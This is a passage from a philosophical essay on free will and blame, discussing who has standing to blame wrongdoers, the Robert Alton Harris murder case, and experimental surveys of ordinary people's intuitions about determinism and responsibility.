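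Her hardest case is about two schoolgirls, Molly and Naomi, who hear that an unpopular boy is going to ask one of them to a dance. He asks Molly, who humiliates him, and Naomi blames her. If both girls had decided in advance to humiliate him, Isserow can say that Naomi has already shown her lack of commitment. But if Naomi had given it no thought, and would simply have done the same when he asked, Isserow has to allow her to blame Molly. Many people will find that hard to accept, but Isserow suspects they are picturing a girl who has been a snob before. Isserow thinks people who lack a commitment usually show it somewhere.

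This brings her close to Todd in practice. Samuel's regret that he can't steal is probably enough for her to deny him standing too. She and Todd would still disagree about Eli if he had never had a dishonest thought but would have kept this one wallet. In real life, anyone who says Eli would have kept it needs some evidence. If the evidence is that he once kept too much change from a shopkeeper and thinks nothing of it, he is a hypocrite in the ordinary sense.

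Someone could also regain the standing to blame. Todd considers Paul, who left his wife and baby at 25 to travel the world and is a devoted husband and father at 45. When Paul hears that another young man has done the same, he is entitled to blame him. But he can't say he doesn't understand how anyone could do such a thing, because he does.

### "Let's see you do better"

In *Let's See You Do Better*, Todd (2024) derives the ban on hypocritical blame from a wider rule that you may criticise someone by a given standard only if you are better than they are by that standard. In his main example, Dan makes fun of Lucy's drawing of a dragon, and she tells him to do better. If his own dragon is no better, he has to take the criticism back. Drawing a bad dragon is not immoral, so Todd concludes that standing matters for all criticism of people, not only moral blame.

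One objection is that film critics criticise films they couldn't make. Todd answers that critics are really complaining that the director has offered amateur work as professional, which they haven't done themselves. He also separates criticising a person from pointing out a fault. In a 1940 film, Thomas Edison tells a workman that a spring won't work. When the workman challenges him to make a better one, Edison replies that a fellow can recognise a bad egg without being able to lay one. Similarly, Todd's rule would forbid only Eli's indignation. Eli could still tell Dana that the money isn't hers and that she ought to return it, even if he would have kept it himself.

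Admitting your own faults is not enough to make your indignation at someone else's acceptable. Todd imagines two vegetarians who both give in and order meat on the same day. One of them confesses, says he feels terrible, and then calls the other a contemptible animal killer. The confession doesn't entitle him to say this, because he did no better.

The rule is harder to apply to someone who was never tested. Todd says that being better than someone amounts to being able to do better, in the relevant sense of "able". He admits he can't say in general which sense that is, only that it depends on the context. So before Eli can know whether he may blame Dana, he has to answer the question about "could" for himself as well as for her.

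An example that Isserow uses against an earlier view might also seem to count against Todd's rule. Cara does far more for the environment than Carl, but on one bad day she throws a cigarette butt out of a car. Carl admits that she is generally better than he is, but still blames her, and his humility makes him look better. Todd could reply that the standard here concerns only littering, and that Carl meets it. If so, Eli only has to be better than Dana about returning other people's money, not a better person overall.

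### A designer who blames

Todd also uses standing to argue against compatibilism, in *Manipulation and Moral Standing* (2012). The argument starts with the goddess Diana, who assembles a zygote so that Ernie will commit a murder thirty years later. It would be outrageous for her to blame him for it. A compatibilist who thinks Ernie is responsible will say this is because Diana lacks standing to blame him, but Todd thinks this explanation fails.

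King (2015), in *Manipulation Arguments and the Moral Standing to Blame*, describes how Todd replaces Diana with a God who determines everything that happens, and who does nothing wrong because his plan produces the best possible world. Todd argues that involvement in someone's wrongdoing removes the standing to blame them only if the involvement was itself wrong or reduced the wrongdoer's freedom. God's involvement was not wrong, and compatibilists can't say that it reduced Ernie's freedom, so they can't explain why God may not blame Ernie. Todd's explanation is that determinism leaves Ernie without free will, so nobody may blame him.

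King objects that if Ernie's lack of free will were the explanation, blame from anyone else would seem just as odd as blame from God, and it doesn't. He thinks blameless involvement can be enough to remove someone's standing to blame. Suppose, for example, that Charlie knows Linus is trying to lose weight, but takes him to dinner next door to a wonderful ice cream shop. When Linus buys a scoop, Charlie scolds him. Charlie may have done nothing wrong by choosing that restaurant, but he is not the right person to scold Linus.

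In his 2019 paper, Todd answers that if Linus has a complaint, it is that Charlie's choice showed how little he cared about the diet. Todd also gives an example in which someone involved in a wrong can still blame another person for it. Jonas, a commander in a Nazi death camp, secretly saves as many prisoners as he can. To keep up appearances, he has to order someone to check the fence and sound the alarm if prisoners are escaping. He picks the soldier he thinks most likely to let them go, but the soldier sounds the alarm, and the Nazis execute the prisoners. Jonas can still blame the soldier for obeying his order.

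This is a good reply to King, but it also gives the compatibilist a way to explain Diana's case. Unlike Jonas, she wanted the wrong to happen, so she can hardly complain about it. The God of Todd's argument wants wrongs to happen only as part of the best possible world, and it is much less clear that he lacks the standing to condemn them. Todd argues in a later paper, *Does God have the moral standing to blame?*, that if compatibilism is true, such a God would have standing to blame the people whose acts he determines. If so, anyone who finds that impossible to believe would have to give up compatibilism, but compatibilists with no firm view about what such a God may do can accept Todd's conclusion.

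Eli didn't design Dana or have any hand in what she did, so this dispute doesn't affect whether he may blame her.

### Robert Alton Harris

The philosopher Gary Watson discussed a much worse crime in his essay "Responsibility and the Limits of Evil" (1987), and *Being Sympathetic to Bad-History Wrongdoers*, by Agule, retells the case. In 1978, Robert Alton Harris (no relation to Sam Harris) and his brother wanted a car for a bank robbery in California. They kidnapped two teenagers, Michael Baker and John Mayeski, who were getting lunch before going fishing. Harris promised not to hurt them, then shot them both dead, telling Baker to "quit crying, and die like a man". Later he laughed about it and ate one of their hamburgers.

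Harris was born months early, after his drunken father attacked his mother. His father beat him with a bamboo cane, and would load a gun, threaten to shoot him and tell him to run. His mother abandoned him when he was 14. He spent most of his early teens in youth institutions and prisons, where he was raped several times and twice tried to kill himself.

People who read about the murders feel horror and anger. Many also feel sympathy when they read about Harris's childhood, but the anger doesn't go away. Watson described his own reaction as ambivalence. One explanation is that the childhood damaged Harris so badly that he was not fully responsible. A psychiatrist testified that Harris had antisocial personality disorder, probably because of how people had treated him. But Harris could plan a complicated crime, and his efforts to avoid capture suggest that he knew how others would see it.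 Agule thinks we would remain uneasy even if we knew exactly how responsible Harris was, because blame and sympathy are both appropriate and they conflict.

Harris's cruelty was an intelligible response to what he had gone through, and Watson thought that he himself might well have become as vile if he had gone through the same. This is a background swap, and Watson claims only that he *might* have. Harris's brother was abused by the same father, and he helped with the kidnapping but did not join Harris in eating the teenagers' food.

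Watson felt a kind of equality with Harris that made him feel less entitled to blame him, since for all Watson knew, he could take no credit for having turned out better. But he did not conclude that Harris was innocent. By the tests of Todd and Isserow, Watson was fully entitled to blame Harris, because he was committed to the values that Harris violated and had never done anything comparable. His hesitation seems closer to humility than to a lack of standing, and humility is compatible with holding someone responsible. Pete Wilson, the governor of California, spoke of his compassion for "Robert Harris the child" when he refused to spare Harris's life, and the state executed Harris in 1992.

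## How people answer the question, and what sways them

Harris says his definition of free will is the popular one, and philosophers often make similar claims for their own views. Kane wrote that most ordinary people start out as "natural incompatibilists". Dennett wrote that when ordinary people hold someone responsible, it doesn't matter to them whether that person could have done otherwise. Since the early 2000s, philosophers and psychologists have tested such claims by asking people questions about short stories.

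### Jill's necklace and the twins' wallets

In *Surveying Freedom* (2005), Nahmias, Morris and colleagues questioned Florida State University undergraduates who had not yet studied free will. The four authors were evenly split between compatibilists and incompatibilists. They avoided the word "determinism" because many students thought it meant the opposite of free will. In their first story, a supercomputer knows all the laws of nature and the complete state of the world. Twenty years before Jeremy Hall is born, it works out that he will rob a bank at 6 pm on 26 January 2195, and he does. Other students read versions in which Jeremy saves a child from a burning building or goes jogging.

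Their second story is about twins, Fred and Barney, whose genes and upbringing completely cause their beliefs and values. The selfish Jerksons adopt Fred and the kindly Kindersons adopt Barney. As adults, each finds a wallet containing $1,000 and the owner's identification, with nobody around. Each thinks it over, and Fred keeps the money while Barney returns it. The students also read that each twin would have done what the other did if he had grown up in the other's home.

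A third story, from *Is Incompatibilism Intuitive?* (Nahmias, Morris and colleagues, 2006), is a version of the replay. A universe starts over and over from the same conditions with the same laws, and everything must happen the same way each time. Jill decides to steal a necklace every time.

| Story | Acted of own free will | Deserves blame or praise | Could have done otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
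| Jeremy robs a bank | 76% | 83% | 67% |
| Jeremy saves a child | 68% | 88% | 38% |
| Jeremy goes jogging | 79% | – | 43% |
| Jill steals a necklace | 66% | 77% | – |
| Fred keeps the wallet | 76% | 60% | 65% |
| Barney returns the wallet | 76% | 64% | 65% |

(For the last column, the 2005 paper gives 76% for the twins in its text, but its own count is 20 students out of 31.)

Most students therefore didn't react as Kane predicted. But only 14 to 36 people answered each question about Jeremy or the twins, so the exact percentages mean little. Twenty-one of 35 students blamed Fred, which could easily happen by chance if opinion were evenly divided. Fewer students blamed Fred than blamed Jeremy, perhaps because hearing about his upbringing softened them, but the groups are too small to be sure.

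The researchers also tried stories in which someone manipulates a person's brain to make him act in a certain way. Almost everyone said that he was neither free nor responsible. These students seem to have distinguished manipulation from ordinary determinism, as people may well do before working through Pereboom's four cases.

In his review of Harris's book, Nahmias describes a story much like Frankfurt's. Here Black is a neuroscientist with a brain scanner who wants Jones to vote for the Democrat, and again he never has to step in. Nearly 70% of participants agreed that Jones voted of his own free will and was responsible for his vote, though only a minority agreed that he could have chosen not to vote for the Democrat. So at least some people disagree with line 3 of the popular argument, which says that a free act requires an alternative.

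### A question about everyone and a question about Bill

In *Moral Responsibility and Determinism* (2007), Nichols and Knobe got very different answers by changing the question. They described two universes to undergraduates at the University of Utah. In Universe A, earlier events completely cause everything that happens, including every decision. Universe B is the same except that human decisions don't have to happen as they do. Over 90% of the students thought our universe was more like B.

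They then asked some of the students whether it is possible for a person in Universe A to be fully morally responsible for their actions, and 86% said no. They told others about Bill, who lives in Universe A and burns down his house with his wife and three children inside so that he can be with his secretary. Of these students, 72% said Bill was fully responsible. When the researchers shortened the story and asked whether it was *possible* that Bill was fully responsible, 50% said yes, still far more than the 14% who said yes to the general question.

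Nichols and Knobe suspected that people have an incompatibilist theory of responsibility and that anger at Bill stops them from applying it. To test this, they asked people about two men, one who commits a rape and one who cheats on his taxes. In Universe A, a clear majority said that the rapist could be fully responsible, but most said that the tax cheat could not. In Universe B, most people said that either man could be.

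The comparison suggests that emotion matters, but emotion can't explain everything. Jogging gives people no reason to be angry, yet 79% of the Florida students said that Jeremy went jogging of his own free will, though that question wasn't about responsibility. Nichols and Knobe lean towards the view that the emotional answer is mistaken, but they point out that people whose emotions are impaired sometimes make bizarre moral judgments, so feeling may be part of how people normally judge responsibility. When they explained the conflict to 19 students and asked which answer to keep, ten chose the general one and nine chose the one about Bill.

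Dana's friend is talking about causes in general, while Eli is thinking about a particular woman who kept somebody's money. Each may be honestly reporting what seems obvious, and each might answer differently if asked the other's question.

An earlier experiment by Nichols concerns the replay itself. He asked children and adults about events such as a girl stealing a candy bar and a pot of water coming to the boil, and whether each event had to happen if everything in the world had been the same right up until then. Both age groups were more likely to say yes about the water than about the theft. Many people therefore don't find it obvious that Dana would keep the wallet every time, so Harris can't take line 1 for granted when he addresses them.

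Most of this research used American students, but some studies have covered other countries. Hagop Sarkissian and colleagues (2010) questioned students in the United States, Hong Kong, India and Colombia. In all four places, most said that our universe is not deterministic and that nobody could be fully responsible in one that was. Ivar Hannikainen and colleagues (2019) surveyed 5,268 people in twenty countries about a particular wrongdoer. On the whole, people held him responsible even if he had no alternative or was not the ultimate source of his act. Being the source mattered more to American, European and Middle Eastern participants than to Asian ones. Everywhere, people who did better on a test of reflective thinking were more likely to see a conflict between free will and determinism. The apparent disagreement between the two surveys fits the Utah results, since the first survey asked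 a general question and the second asked about one person.

### Whether people understand the stories

Both sides have tried to explain away the results they don't like by arguing that participants misread the stories. *Explaining Away Incompatibilist Intuitions* (Murray and Nahmias, 2012) makes this argument for the compatibilists. They think many people take determinism to mean that a person's beliefs, wishes and decisions make no difference to what she does. They call this *bypassing*, and it doesn't follow from determinism. If determinism is true, Dana's wish for the money helped cause her to keep it, and she might have returned it if she had cared more about the owner. If her mind had been bypassed, she would have kept it whatever she wanted.

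Other researchers have repeatedly found the same misreading. In *Do People Think That Free Will Is Incompatible with Determinism?*, Knobe (2025) describes people who say that in a determined universe, actions would not depend on beliefs and values, but a computer's output would still depend on its data and code. People also think that someone in such a universe could give in to a craving for ice cream but could not resist it.

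Knobe thinks these answers show what people really believe, which is that determinism would undermine ordinary human action. He therefore doesn't think researchers should rewrite their stories until people stop answering this way. He may be right about what people believe, but that gives little support to Harris's conclusion. If people reject free will in a determined universe because they think their own deliberation would have no effect there, their reason is false.

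Nadelhoffer, Rose and colleagues (2020), in *Natural Compatibilism, Indeterminism, and Intrusive Metaphysics*, found the opposite mistake. They gave the supercomputer story and the repeating universe to 1,296 people in the United States, in versions with a person or a robot as the main character. They asked how likely it was, from 0 to 100, that the main character would do something other than what the computer predicted, or something different the next time round. The correct answer is 0, but half the people who read about a particular act gave a higher number, as did 64% of those who read a general version. They seem to have read chance into a story that ruled it out. People did this less when the character was a robot.

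Among those who answered 0 and had read about a person, only 39% said he was free, compared with 66% to 79% in the original surveys. The researchers conclude that those surveys gave poor evidence for compatibilism.

Their own analysis suggests, however, that people first judge that Jeremy is free and then conclude that he might do something else. If so, leaving out everyone who thought he might do something else also leaves out many who thought him free, which by itself would lower the percentage of the remaining participants who judge him free. An incompatibilist can answer that people who reason this way connect freedom with an open future. But some of them may have doubted the story, since 66% of participants thought that what it described was impossible.

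Samuel Murray (not the Murray of the bypassing research) thinks both sides have the same problem, which is that the people they study may not understand determinism. In *Do People Understand Determinism?*, Murray, Dykhuis and Nadelhoffer gave each of 556 people one of seven stories from earlier studies and checked whether they could draw three simple conclusions from it. Only 16 (3%) got all three right, and 190 (34%) got none.

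In an online exchange with Knobe, Murray added that many participants contradict themselves. They agree that a person will do something no matter what, but also that there was a slight chance he would choose not to, even if the laws of nature and everything else were the same. Murray infers that people who haven't taken a philosophy class have no concept of determinism, so there is no popular view of it to discover. Knobe thinks that people have the same conflicting intuitions as philosophers but don't spend decades trying to resolve them. Neither knew what evidence would decide between these explanations.

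### With everything the same, or with something changed

When Dana thinks "I could have returned it", she might mean that she could have returned it in an exact replay, as libertarians hold, or only if something had been different, as in Dennett's putting example. In 2004, Nahmias and his colleagues asked people which they meant when they had this kind of thought after a difficult choice. Sixty-two per cent chose "only if something had been different", such as what came to mind as they deliberated. Thirty-five per cent chose "even if everything at the moment of choice had been exactly the same", and 3 per cent chose neither.

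That seems to support Dennett, but people who say this generally believe that their own universe is not deterministic, and they may suppose that different thoughts really could have occurred to them. To test whether the weaker ability is *enough* for free will, researchers have to ask about a universe where people have only that ability.

Nadelhoffer, Yin and Graves did this in three online studies, reported in *Folk Intuitions and the Conditional Ability to Do Otherwise*. In the first, 257 Americans read about a man called Jim, or about themselves, deciding to walk the dog. In one version, the universe is like a garden of forking paths, and Jim could always have acted differently even if everything before his decision had been the same. In the other, it is like a train on tracks, and he could have acted differently only if something earlier had been different.

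In the forking-paths version, 90% agreed that Jim had free will, while in the train version 22% agreed and 65% disagreed. Opinion about responsibility in the train version was more evenly divided, with 37% holding Jim responsible and 44% not. In the third study, with 246 people, the character murders a stranger, and the story describes his brain as a complex biological computer whose events are as determined as everything else. Again only about a quarter said that he had free will, but 46% held him responsible and 39% did not.

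The researchers had predicted most of this, and they left out people who failed basic questions about the story. Their wording is open to objection, though, because the train story includes the claim that only one choice was "genuinely open" to Jim, which many compatibilists deny. Nadelhoffer and colleagues reply that this follows from determinism once the past and the laws of nature are held fixed. It does, but philosophers disagree about whether to hold them fixed, and the wording gives participants one side's answer before they respond.

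A compatibilist may also suspect that the train made people think of bypassing. The researchers tested for this and found that two explanations fitted the data equally well. People may have denied that Jim had free will because they thought his decisions made no difference, or they may have thought his decisions made no difference because they had already decided he lacked free will. The researchers prefer the second explanation because of earlier research that separated the two.

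### How blame affects "could"

The computer in Jeremy's story is infallible in every version, and the physics is the same whether he robs a bank or saves a child. Yet 14 of 21 students said he could have chosen not to rob the bank, while only 8 of 21 said he could have chosen not to save the child. These samples are small, but other experiments have found a similar pattern.

Jonathan Phillips and Joshua Knobe (2009) told people about a ship's captain in a storm who can save his ship only by throwing something overboard. Some read that he threw his cargo over, and others that he threw his wife. People were more willing to say that he was *forced* to act when he threw the cargo, although the storm left him the same two options either way. Phillips and Fiery Cushman (2017) found that people who had to answer quickly were more likely to call immoral acts impossible than people who had time to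 reflect.

These results suggest that people don't consider every alternative equally when they ask whether someone had one. Not robbing a bank is decent, so it comes to mind readily as something Jeremy could have done. Leaving a child to burn is monstrous, so people hardly count it as an option. Similarly, Eli may find it obvious that Dana could have returned the wallet partly because he thinks she should have. If so, he can't use "she could have returned it" as independent support for blaming her.

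Clark, Winegard and Baumeister (2019), in *Forget the Folk*, suggest that people also want to be able to hold wrongdoers responsible, and that this helps to explain why researchers keep getting conflicting results. This motive would lead people to see free will in almost any universe where someone has done something terrible. It would not explain why so many people also think the jogger was free.

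It has been harder to show the reverse, that beliefs about free will affect moral behaviour. Kathleen Vohs and Jonathan Schooler reported in 2008 that people cheated more after reading a passage that denied free will. Monroe, Brady and Malle (2016) note that a project to repeat 100 prominent psychology experiments failed to reproduce this result. In their own four studies, weakening people's general belief in free will had no effect on how much those people blamed others, but blame did depend on how much capacity for choice they thought the wrongdoer had. Harris says that losing his sense of free will improved his ethics, and Nahmias replied that evidence from more than one person would be useful. If Monroe and colleagues are right, readers whom Harris convinces may go on blaming people much as before.

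### Why there seem to have been options

People feel that they had options whether or not they have a theory about free will, and one proposal tries to explain this feeling without assuming that the future was open. *Solution to the free will homework problem*, a write-up by members of a discussion group, sets out a procedure that a mind might use to answer questions of the form "Could X have happened?":

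1. Start from what actually happened and look for an imagined history that branches off at some point and ends with X.
2. Reject any history that conflicts with something you know, but ignore whatever you know only because X didn't happen.
3. If a history is left, answer yes.

Suppose Dana asks whether she could have returned the wallet. She imagines standing on the same street, deciding to return it and walking to the post office. She knows that the post office was open and that she had the address. She also knows that she decided to keep the money, but she ignores this as part of the procedure. To rule out this history, she would need a full account of how her brain turns her situation into a decision, which she can't access. So she answers yes, and she would answer yes even if determinism were true.

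The group isn't sure that people really think this way, and mentions a problem case. If you are asked whether you could have burned your money instead of spending it, you may know yourself well enough to be certain you would never have done it. The procedure would then seem to give the answer no, though many people would say they could have burned the money but would never have wanted to. To get this ordinary answer, the search would have to leave out what people know about their own wishes, much as Knowles leaves out Freddy's tastes when he lists the flavours on the van.

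If something like this is correct, the feeling of having had options isn't evidence against determinism, because people would have it whether or not determinism is true. The feeling also isn't a mere illusion, because the search rejects histories in which the post office was shut or someone had tied Dana to a chair, and so picks out what was within her reach given her circumstances. Compatibilists think this is all "could" needs to mean. A libertarian will say that Dana felt something stronger, that the choice itself was open.

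### What a survey can settle

Surveys can test Harris's account of the popular idea of free will, and philosophers' claims that their own view is common sense. On the evidence so far, Harris is right about some people answering some questions. Nahmias and colleagues think that whether a view is common sense matters most for incompatibilists, because their theories require more of the world before anyone can count as free. If people don't ordinarily think freedom requires these extra conditions, incompatibilists need another reason to require them. The consequence argument is meant to provide one, but surveys can't show whether its premises are true.

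Even a unanimous survey would not show whether determinism takes away free will. People make predictable mistakes about probability, and nobody settles the right probability by vote. They might be just as wrong about responsibility, whether they think determinism removes it or not.

Harris could disregard the surveys by saying that he uses "free will" in a technical sense, as a logician uses "valid". He could then show that nobody has free will in that sense, but he would need a further argument to show that Eli assumes that kind of free will when he blames Dana for keeping the money.
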